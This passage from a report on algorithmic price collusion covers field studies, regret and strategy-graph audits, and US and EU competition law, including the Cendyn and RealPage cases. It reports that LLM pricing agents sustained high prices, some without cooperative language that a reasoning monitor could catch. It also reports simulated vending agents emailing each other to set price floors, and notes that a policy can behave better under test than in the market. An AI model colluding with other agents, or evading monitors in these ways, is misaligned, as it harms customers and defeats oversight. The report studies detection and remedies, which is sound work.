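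In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that the effect on rents should be small. They cite an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, which was about 1.5 percent of rent. About 94 percent of American apartments were occupied in February 2026. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from its neighbours, so competition between such buildings is already weak and landlords gain less from ending it. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Their argument could explain why the increase is small, but it does not show that landlords set rents independently.

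### Why the same prices fit several explanations

Pooling data can also change rents without any coordination. Hundreds of landlords may each raise rents because they learn that demand is strong across the city. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish this effect from coordination. They calculate the full range of costs that could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, whatever information each of them had. If those costs are implausible even under the most favourable assumption about information, competition can't explain the rents, and some threat of future punishment becomes a more likely explanation.

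Shared data does not have a predictable effect on prices. Doane and colleagues argue that landlords who could see each other's empty apartments would compete harder, cutting rents whenever their rivals had vacancies. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025), Byrne, de Roos and colleagues studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement took away one firm's access to detailed, up-to-date prices from its rivals. Competition weakened and margins rose. The firm could no longer react quickly, and its rivals could rely on it to keep its price steady. Fortune (2025) reports that RealPage's proposed settlement bars it from using private data less than a year old. The petrol case suggests that limiting data will not always lower prices.

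Differences in reaction speed also make margins hard to compare. Suppose the wholesale price of petrol rises by 5 cents. A station with new software passes the increase on the same day, while its neighbour takes a week. For that week the first station's margin is 5 cents higher, only because it reacted faster. When wholesale prices fall, the slower station has the higher margin. These differences might average out over several years, but they can distort a short study, especially if costs mostly moved in one direction. The German researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing lone stations with competing ones, since passing on costs faster should affect both.

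High margins can also spread without new software, because people, like programs, can follow a price leader. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes how Australian petrol stations moved from a weekly price cycle to a longer, less predictable one. In the new cycle, a few stations raise their prices first and the others follow over several days. Byrne estimates that the change raised margins by roughly 30 percent, which is close to the German effect.

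### Has anyone found learned collusion in a real market?

The German study still comes closest to showing learned collusion in a real market. Stations reacted faster to price cuts, margins rose only where every competitor had adopted an algorithm, and the rise took about a year. These results fit the laboratory account, in which agents learn that undercutting is unprofitable. They could also arise without any learning if a single vendor sold neighbouring stations a program that matches price cuts. As of February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim knew of no field study of algorithmic collusion earlier than their own, apart from the German one.

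*Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "now substantial". That is fair for pricing software in general, though the effect depends on the market, and the merchants in Musolff's study began by cutting their prices. It would be too strong for agents that learn to collude independently, because none of these studies shows that two programs with separate suppliers and data learned to sustain high prices in a real market.

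There is even less evidence for language models. All the research on language-model sellers that *Who Leads and Who Collects* reviews comes from experiments, and there appears to be no published field study of such sellers.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that learned collusion is rare, because the missing information about software that makes collusion hard to prove would also make it hard to detect. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities carry out a census of the software petrol stations use. Germany already has the price records, so a census there could show whether margins also rose where neighbouring stations bought their software from different vendors.

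## Ways to detect the behaviour and trace it to an agent

A competition authority could use a census of pricing software to learn which programs firms use, but not whether any of them has learned to keep prices high. That requires a test, and the tests the authority can run depend on whether it sees only public prices or also a seller's records, the trained software, or the text that a language-model agent writes.

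### Screening market prices

Authorities have long used screens, statistical tests that pick out markets worth investigating, to search for cartels. A screen may test for margins that are higher where fewer firms compete, prices that hardly move, or rivals' bids that rise and fall together.

Screens are easier to apply to auctions for public contracts than to ordinary shops. The recorded bids show which contracts a company would have won by bidding a little less, whereas a shop has no record of the customers that a lower price would have attracted. Economists can use the bids to check whether a company's bidding makes sense if it was trying to win on its own. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that one such test, by Chassang and colleagues (2022), needs every participant's bids.

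False alarms are a problem when cartels are rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local markets, 20 of which have a cartel. A screen that catches 80 percent of cartels and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other markets would flag 16 cartels and 49 honest markets. Honest rivals can also move together for good reasons, such as shared suppliers or a holiday rush. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 days of auction data from the Ethereum blockchain and found honest bidders so strongly correlated that a screen would need a very high threshold to keep false alarms to 5 percent, however much data it used.

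Screens also miss some cases. For example, one that looks for stable prices would miss price cycles like those in Klein's simulations. Even when a screen correctly finds high prices in a market, it doesn't show which seller's agent is responsible.

### Auditing one seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose testing one seller at a time. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most given its rivals' prices, so it should have almost no swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. In the logit market, a seller that stays at 1.776 beside a rival at the same price gives up about 0.032 a round by not undercutting. This loss counts as regret whether the seller's software learned to avoid retaliation or never learned to undercut, so an auditor does not have to settle the dispute about punishment.

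The seller gives the auditor a log that records, for every round, the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its software assigned to each possible price. The seller doesn't share its source code. The auditor then follows four steps, given here as revised in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025).

1. Estimate what other prices would have sold. If the software had a 10 percent chance of charging 1.60, did so, and sold to 60 percent of customers, the auditor enters 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 for that price. In rounds when the software could have charged 1.60 but picked another price, the entry for 1.60 is zero. Over many rounds the entries average out to the true figure of 0.60.
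2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have earned the most in its place, and add up the gains. The total, averaged per round, is the estimated regret.
3. Repeat the calculation for every production cost that the regulator considers plausible, and keep the lowest regret.
4. Add a margin for statistical error. If r is the regret the regulator is willing to tolerate, the seller passes when the result is no more than 2r.

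The original audit required the software to charge every possible price occasionally. The refined version drops that requirement, but the auditor assumes the worst case for the seller at any price the software never charged. In that case, the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it used or, if it used no lower price, would have sold to every customer. A seller that charged the competitive price of 1.473 in every round would fail, because the auditor would assume it could have sold to all customers, instead of 47 percent, at a slightly lower price. To pass, it would have to try lower prices occasionally.

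The audit needs a lot of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

rounds = 2 · ln(2k² / w) · (k · h / r)² · (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, h is the highest of them, m is the smallest probability the software gives to any price it uses, and w is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. To catch the seller at 1.776, the regulator would have to set r at about 0.016. With Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives about 630 billion rounds, or 20,000 years at one price a second. With five prices, each charged at least 10 percent of the time, it gives about 630 million rounds, or 20 years, but the seller would be pricing at random at least half the time.

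These are worst-case guarantees, and a sharper statistical analysis might lower them considerably. But the error margin in step 4 comes from the same calculation, so in the 15-price example even a seller with no measured regret could not pass before about 160 billion rounds. Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales, and they leave reducing the data it needs as an open question.

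### Harmful sellers that still pass

The largest gap is that the regulator doesn't know sellers' costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The learners usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012 a round. If the regulator also considered a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate dropped to about 0.003, because 0.60 is a sensible price for a seller with higher costs. Ignoring the error margin, a threshold of 0.006 would catch this seller only if the regulator could rule out the higher cost. Software vendors could help by logging the cost that each client enters.

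A seller can also pass the audit while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. But the audit catches sellers that use private information to avoid competing. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognize customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and swap regret includes that missed gain.

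The audit also fails some innocent sellers, because a badly written program has high regret even if it has never colluded. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are widely available. Hartline adds that a seller that deliberately leads prices upwards looks the same in the data as one that has simply set its price too high.

The audit passes or fails each seller separately, which helps trace the behaviour to an agent. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, one seller's fixed mix of prices leads its rival's algorithm to charge more. The audit would fail the first seller and pass the rival.

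### Testing the trained policy

Hartline points out that an authority reading the code of a Q-learner that has learned to collude would find no intent to do so. The learned behaviour is in the Q-learner's table of numbers. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing the sellers' policies, recording the price each one sets in every possible situation, and mapping which situation leads to which.

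The method was developed on a market with two sellers and three possible prices, which gives nine possible pairs of last prices. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine pairs lead directly to both sellers charging the low price. In a typical collusive one, both sellers end up charging the high price and stay there. They move to it directly if both last charged the low price, and the other seven pairs lead to both charging the low price first. Eight pairs therefore pass through the low-price pair, counting that pair itself, and only two lead directly to the end point. An auditor can count the pairs that pass through such a bottleneck and the pairs that lead directly to the end point without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

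Eschenbaum and Meylahn then tested 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learners that could choose among 15 prices and varied in patience. The profit-based measure of collusion correlated at 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck and at −0.67 with the number of direct routes to the end point. Each correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the method has no cutoff above which a pair counts as colluding. The method also overlooks sellers that punish a price cut forever. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that it treats as competitive contained a high price protected by such a threat, though Q-learners rarely learned one.

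The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of sellers and the rounds they remember. Two sellers that choose among 15 prices and remember one round can face 225 situations, but three sellers that remember two rounds can face more than 11 million. A language-model agent that reads text can face too many situations to list.

The experiments that researchers have run on trained Q-learners could also serve as checks before a firm deploys an agent:

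| Test | What would be a warning sign | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller's price down, then up, for a round | The rival cuts its price after the cut but not after the rise | High prices that do not depend on retaliation |
| Pair the agent with unfamiliar rivals | Prices stay high | Agents that restore high prices by learning together after deployment |
| Compute the most profitable plan against a frozen rival | The agent could not do better by undercutting | High prices that last because no seller looks for a better plan |

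A vendor would probably test its agent against a copy, but the agent may face very different software in the market. Computing the best plan also requires the rival's policy, which a competitor is unlikely to share with anyone but an authority. Low prices in the re-pairing test are weak evidence of safety, because Calvano and colleagues' re-paired sellers recovered most of their extra profit once they could learn again. The vendor would learn more by repeating the test with learning switched on.

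In any simulator test, a policy can also behave better than it would in the market, just as Volkswagen's cars recognized emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Hartline and colleagues use that scandal to argue for auditing records from real sales. An authority that tests a policy has to verify that the firm uses the same policy in the market, and test it again if it keeps learning.

### Reading what an agent writes

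A language-model agent explains its prices, so an overseer might catch collusion by reading the explanations. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in the two-seller logit market and eight of them in a three-seller version. They checked whether the factors an agent said it was reacting to matched the patterns in its prices, and whether its prices were as cooperative or competitive as its writing suggested.

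Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most. Its profit gain was 98 percent with two sellers and 36 percent with three. It wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a reader of its notes could have identified the coordination. GPT-5 described what it was reacting to more accurately than any other model but still reached 56 and 27 percent. The small model Mistral 7B reached 18 and 10 percent without using any cooperative language, so a search for such language would have missed it.

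The paper's title says that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, which is a stronger claim than these results support. They show that accurate reasoning is no sign of competitive pricing and that monitoring alone is not enough. The three-seller results also varied widely and come from only six runs per model.

Monitoring is most useful when agents make explicit agreements. Andon Labs' simulated vending businesses proposed price floors by email, in plain language that even a simple filter could flag. Agents that just match each other's prices send no such message. They may write in their private notes only that the rival charges $1.90 and that matching it protects the margin, and a competing shop might write the same. Lee and Park's measure counts a price as cooperative only if it is clearly above the rival's last price, so two agents that match each other near the monopoly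 price count as neutral.

A monitor has to consider what an agent's sentences mean, not just search them for suspicious words. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) collected 1,610 sentences about price wars from sellers running on the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Sellers whose prompt led to higher prices wrote 53 percent of these sentences, hardly more than the other sellers, but they wrote 74 percent of the sentences about avoiding a price war.

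### Keeping prices down in the first place

Garra also tested three ways to prevent high prices. The tests used Fish and colleagues' two prompts, one stressing profitability and the other the extra sales from a lower price. Each combination ran seven times for 300 rounds.

| Intervention | Collusion index, profitability prompt | Collusion index, lower-price prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
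| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning helped, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with the profitability prompt. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, an outright ban in the prompt had no effect, so instructions seem unreliable.

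The deduction for damages grew with the average price in the market and with how much a seller had overcharged so far. The agents observed only their reduced profit and showed no sign of having identified the cause. The deduction lowered prices more than the warning did, but a regulator would need to know the competitive price to calculate it, and in a real market that price is usually unknown.

The third seller charged random prices around 1.47 and pulled the others' prices down to about 1.3, below even the competitive level for that market. Any extra competitor would cause some of this drop. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) argues more generally that any sustained high price is vulnerable to sellers who defect. A regulator would find this method hard to use because the seller charging random prices has to be a real shop with real stock.

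With only seven runs per condition and one model, the exact ranking of the three measures is uncertain.

Online marketplaces have another option, because they decide which sellers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. Suppose a marketplace shows only the cheaper of the two headphone sellers and picks one at random if they tie. If both charge 1.776, each earns about 0.28 a round on average. A seller that cut its price by one cent would earn 0.55, whereas without the rule the same cut would hardly change its profit.

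Patient sellers could still collude under this rule. The discount factor needed to sustain a price of 1.776 rises from 0.24 to about 0.5, still far below the 0.95 used in most simulations. If they keep that price, customers are worse off than without the rule, because they see only one product and 71 percent buy instead of 83 percent. Johnson and colleagues' simulations with Q-learners suggest that a marketplace may need rules that also depend on past behaviour. For example, it could keep showing a seller that cut its price even after its rival retaliates, which would weaken the punishment.

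### Measuring one agent's contribution

Once an authority has found harm, it may want to know how much each agent caused. One method is to replace one agent with a competitive benchmark, keep everything else the same and measure how much the harm shrinks.

If the two headphone sellers both charge $1.776 and there are 1,000 potential customers, customers lose $271 a round compared with competition. If an agent that always charges the competitive price of $1.473 replaces one seller and the other stays at $1.776, customers gain $171. By this measure, the replaced seller contributed $171 of the harm. The sellers are identical, so the same calculation gives $171 for the other one. The two contributions add up to $342, which is $71 more than the total harm.

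The sum is too large because one low price already protects most customers, who can switch to the cheaper shop. Once the first seller has been replaced, replacing the second reduces the harm by only another $100. An agent's share therefore depends on which one the authority replaces first. Averaging each agent's share over both orders gives about $136, which economists call its Shapley value, and these shares add up to the total harm. But the averaging is a convention for dividing the harm, and neither seller caused exactly $136 of it.

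The remaining agent may also change its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners charged about 1.53 against a rival that always charged the competitive price. If the remaining headphone seller did the same, replacing either seller would save customers $246, and the two contributions would add up to $492. An authority therefore has to specify whether it holds the other agents' prices fixed or lets them respond.

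In other cases, the measured contributions add up to less than the total harm. Suppose a job queue fails when it receives more than 200 requests a second, and ten agents each send 30. If one of them sends one request a second instead, the queue receives 271 and still fails. Each agent's measured contribution is therefore zero, although together they caused the whole failure. Replacing several agents at once would reveal their joint contribution.

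A large drop in harm after an agent is replaced doesn't prove that the agent was worse than others of its type. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped in a Q-learner that had trained with a different partner, prices also collapsed. They conclude that the high prices depended on the particular pair, which makes it hard to call either agent alone the cause.

### Records that make tracing possible

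An investigator has to know which agents were in a market to rerun it with one of them replaced. An identifier attached to every price or request would show which agent sent it, who deployed that agent and which vendor supplied it. The study of German petrol stations lacked this information.

The investigator also needs the version that was running at the time, since an update or retraining can change the policy completely. For a Q-learner, this is a dated copy of the table and settings. For a regret audit, the investigator needs the probability the software gave each price in every round, which is hard to recover later. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can approximate these probabilities from the prices alone if the software changes its behaviour slowly.

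For a language-model agent, the log should include the full prompt, the notes and price history the agent saw, and its reply. In Garra's experiment, prompts that differed by only a few words produced an index of 0.57 in one case and below zero in the other. The reply should be logged because the same model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The log should also include emails and other messages between agents, which may be the only evidence that an agreement was explicit.

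Incident reports connect records that different owners hold. When Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue, each owner would have seen only its own jobs failing. Reports that gave the time, the agent's identifier and the number of requests would let the queue's operator combine what the owners saw. High prices are harder to report because customers seldom know what the competitive price would have been. In Germany, margins began to rise only about a year after stations adopted the software, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of the adoption before anyone had a reason to ask for them.

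## Competition law: can there be an agreement without intent?

Cartel law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it lets them all charge the same high price if each decided on it alone. So even if an authority has complete logs and can show that two shops' pricing agents learned to keep headphones at $1.776, it has no case under that law unless it can also show that the shops agreed on something.

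### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read this as requiring some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a ruling on hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists phrases judges use to describe one, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement need not be written or spoken. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal in itself, whether or not the prices are reasonable. Courts judge most other restraints under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits.

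In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the firms knowingly joined a common plan, but not that they wanted to hurt their customers. The owner of an agent that learned by itself to charge high prices may not have knowingly joined a plan or wanted to hurt customers.

Suppose two petrol stations stand on opposite sides of a road. Each manager can see the other's prices and knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so both keep their prices high. American lawyers call this kind of tacit collusion conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. The law professor Donald Turner gave the classic reason in *The Definition of Agreement under the Sherman Act* (1962), arguing that a court could not write a sensible order against it. The judge would have to either tell each manager to ignore how the other will react, which no competent manager can do, or set the price of petrol.

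Cartels seldom leave documents, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. A plaintiff must show parallel conduct and "plus factors". The Third Circuit names three main ones: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two often prove little, because a firm that merely watches its rivals would also want high prices and avoid cutting them.

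This limits the use of Hartline and colleagues' regret audit in court. A court would want to know whether a seller with high regret didn't cut its price because it had an understanding with its rival or because it expected the rival to match the cut, and the audit cannot show which.

European Union law is a little broader, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dyes, the European Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. But in a 1975 case about sugar, the Court held that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, as long as they have no direct or indirect contact meant to influence one another or reveal their plans. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, it added that parallel prices prove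 a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. If two agents learned separately from displayed prices, that would be another explanation.

### Four ways software can be involved

In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017), the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke describe four situations that differ in how much of the collusion people chose.

They call the simplest one the messenger. People form a cartel and use software to run it, as David Topkins and the other poster sellers did on Amazon. The agreement exists before the software runs, so ordinary cartel law applies.

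A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an unlawful agreement among competitors reached through a common intermediary. When competitors use one vendor to set their prices, the vendor is the hub and its contracts with the firms are the spokes. Price-fixing also requires a rim, an agreement among the firms themselves, but they don't have to meet to make one. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that US agencies have argued that an invitation to act together can be enough if competitors accept it by their conduct, for example by signing up with the same software company. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1939 case in which a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter of demands, with all eight names at the top.

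Ezrachi and Stucke's "predictable agent" scenario is harder to bring under competition law. Each headphone seller separately installs software that immediately matches any price cut, knowing that its rival has done the same and that neither will therefore gain by cutting prices. The owners foresee high prices and welcome them. But predicting a rival's behaviour does not amount to an agreement with the rival, so this is still conscious parallelism.

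The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. However, in a 1984 case about petrol additives, an appeals court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A manager's note that new software would teach the shop next door not to discount might show an anticompetitive purpose. But an owner who turned on a program to raise profit would have an ordinary business reason and perhaps no other purpose.

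In the last situation, which Ezrachi and Stucke call the digital eye, the programs learn by themselves to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues simulated this case. Courts would have none of the evidence they usually rely on, because nobody would have issued an invitation, exchanged assurances or made a plan.

Language-model agents complicate this scheme. When the agents running Andon Labs' simulated vending businesses emailed one another and settled on price floors, their messages had every element of an agreement that a court looks for except a human author. If employees had written them, their firms could not avoid liability by saying they had asked only for profit. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' Sherman Act conviction over threats that a purchasing agent had made in violation of company policy and direct instructions. It is unsettled whether a court would attribute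 a program's promises to its owner in the same way, since a program is not a legal person and cannot be anyone's employee. But the prosecutor would at least have an agreement to attribute to the owner, which is missing in the case of a Q-learner.

### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

American appeals courts have ruled twice on shared pricing software, and both cases involve the same vendor, Cendyn.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw), guests sued several hotel companies on the Las Vegas Strip. Each hotel continuously sent its own rates and occupancy to Cendyn's program, GuestRev, which recommended prices at least once a day. Hotels could reject the recommendations, but staff needed special permission in the software to do so. Cendyn advertised a 90 percent acceptance rate. The hotels had signed up one after another over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004.

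The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the program and follow its prices. The trial court dismissed that claim, and the guests dropped their appeal on it. They continued with a second claim that, even without such an agreement, the separate licences together had raised prices and so restrained trade.

On 15 August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that a hotel that buys advice is still as free to undercut its neighbours, and still has as much to gain by doing so. The court compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells every hotel on the Strip that guests like to sleep late. All the hotels might then charge extra for a late check-out, but they would still compete for the same guests. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

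The footnotes narrow the ruling. The Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels. It added that hotels which agree to follow recommendations are fixing prices even if the recommendations are not binding. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outsider binding control over its prices.

The judges saw the licences as ordinary sales contracts that did not restrain competition in hotel rooms, so they did not apply the rule of reason. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, argues in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that this classification would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, although experts agree that such software can raise prices. The guests asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and later asked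 the Supreme Court to hear it. The Supreme Court declined on 20 April 2026, which does not mean that it endorsed the ruling.

The plaintiffs in *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City, did allege pooling of data. According to their complaint, Cendyn's Rainmaker platform combined each hotel's current, non-public prices and occupancy with those of its competitors and used the result to recommend rates to all of them. They alleged that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew. The hotels accepted about 90 percent of the recommendations. Cendyn allegedly told them to override a recommended price only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it did so. One of its executives had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

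The trial judge dismissed the case, finding that the complaint described no agreement among the hotels themselves (the "rim"). The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. The defendants had argued that hotels which adopted software at different times over fourteen years were not acting in parallel. The court answered that the relevant conduct was their continued use of it from 2018 and how their prices moved afterwards. The hotels' power to override the software did not help them either, since an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if its members sometimes depart from it.

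The judges gave particular weight to the empty rooms. A casino-hotel also earns money when its guests gamble, so it has more reason than an ordinary hotel to cut its rates when bookings fall. Yet in 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The court could "think of no other explanation" than the hotels' confidence that their rivals would not undercut them.

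Other factors may explain at least part of this. US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of the increase. Better forecasting can also raise prices and leave more rooms empty during a recovery, as it may have done for the landlords in Calder-Wang and Kim's study. These doubts matter less at this stage because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The Third Circuit states that it draws no conclusions about how Cendyn's software works, and the guests now have to prove the pooling.

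### Do the two rulings conflict?

Lawyers have described the two rulings as a split. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the second ruling as a break from the first. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* says the second ruling reached the opposite conclusion, but also identifies the alleged pooling of data as a significant variable. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* points out that only the Third Circuit squarely addressed what a plaintiff must allege to show a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

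The two decisions are compatible because the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that the Atlantic City guests won on, and had never alleged the fact most important to that claim. A judge could follow both rulings by letting a case proceed if the complaint describes pooled data and a shared understanding, and dismissing it if the complaint describes only a popular product.

The two courts differ in how much they infer from similar facts. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient, while the Third Circuit treated a 90 percent acceptance rate as support for an agreement. That difference could decide a case with thin evidence of pooling.

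*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. The usual deadline for requesting review was 27 October 2026, although the Court can extend it, and there appears to be no public report of a request. The Court also has a reason to wait, since the trial may show that the software pools no data.

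### RealPage

The largest American cases concern rents. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement among landlords, one to share confidential data through RealPage's software and the other to use the software in a way that aligned their prices. Some of the software's rules, called guardrails, overrode the model's normal output in ways that tended to push rents up. RealPage and the landlords allegedly said that a rising tide lifts all ships.

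RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 on these main terms:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may use the owner's own data and public data, but with narrow exceptions it may not use competitors' private data.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Existing models may not use private data to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
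- Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and must choose their own settings for accepting rents automatically.
- If the software limits how far a rent can fall, it must limit rises equally.
- A monitor oversees RealPage for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

WSOC-TV, a North Carolina station, reports that a judge has approved the settlement, which contains no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage argues that the deal also disposes of the states' claims. The states dispute this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

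The government is imposing similar terms on landlords. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge would forbid the company to agree with other managers or owners, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product, but would exempt general spreadsheets such as Microsoft Excel. The exemption addresses a concern the International Center for Law & Economics raised in the Atlantic City case, when it asked whether petrol stations that put the same formula into Excel would be breaking the law.

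Renters also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, the settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The landlords that settled deny wrongdoing. Before legal fees, the money comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments that Calder-Wang and Kim mention. They estimate the extra rent at $25 a month, so $86 would repay between three and four months of it out of seven years. This comparison is rough because the two groups of apartments are not identical and a settlement reflects the risk of losing in court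 as well as the harm.

In all of these disputes, people at each firm chose a vendor, signed a contract and gave the vendor their data, and the parties disagree about what those people understood at the time. None of the courts had to decide whether programs that learned separately could form an agreement. The RealPage settlement would do little about such programs because it lets the software use public rents, and the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed only displayed prices.

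### New statutes in California and New York

Two states have since changed their laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data, to influence prices. The statute forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price, even if there is no agreement among competitors.

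AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's antitrust law must now make a conspiracy plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. That could help plaintiffs who can show only that rivals used the same program and that their prices rose together, though they would still have to prove the conspiracy later.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software with a "coordinating function", which collects information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents on these recommendations counts as having made an unlawful agreement. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove a separate agreement among landlords. They have to prove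 what the landlord knew about the software, which is much easier than proving what the landlord understood about other landlords.

Neither statute would cover the two headphone sellers if they used programs from different vendors. They would have no common algorithm, and New York's law does not apply to headphones. If both had bought the same program and fed it each other's displayed prices, the program would probably meet California's definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

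### Two routes in European law

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot avoid liability for illegal pricing on the ground that an algorithm set the price, because the algorithm is under the firm's control, like an employee or a consultant working under its direction. This rule makes the firm responsible for a concerted practice once one exists, but it does not make parallel learning a concerted practice.

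The European Court of Justice has accepted that very little contact can be enough for companies to collude. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts at 3 percent, and then changed the software to do so. The Court held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves publicly, reported it or rebutted the presumption in some other way. Customers who said nothing could therefore be treated as a cartel because of a notice in a software product, but only if somebody had sent the notice and they knew about it.

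Article 102 of the treaty does not require an agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold collectively. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on 3 September, explain that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. A footnote adds that the growing use of algorithms "may lead to more findings of collective dominance". Abuse is an objective concept, so the Commission generally does not have to prove intent.

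The guidelines do not presume that firms sharing an algorithm are collectively dominant. They set out four factors, and simulated sellers give an idea of how these might work:

| What the Commission looks for | Two learning sellers |
|---|---|
| A shared sense of the terms of coordination | Calvano and colleagues' sellers usually settled into a stable pattern of prices |
| A way to see whether the others keep to it | They see each other's last price, but Hansen and colleagues' sellers see nothing |
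| A credible deterrent against departing from it | Disputed for Q-learners, and absent where high prices come from errors in learning |
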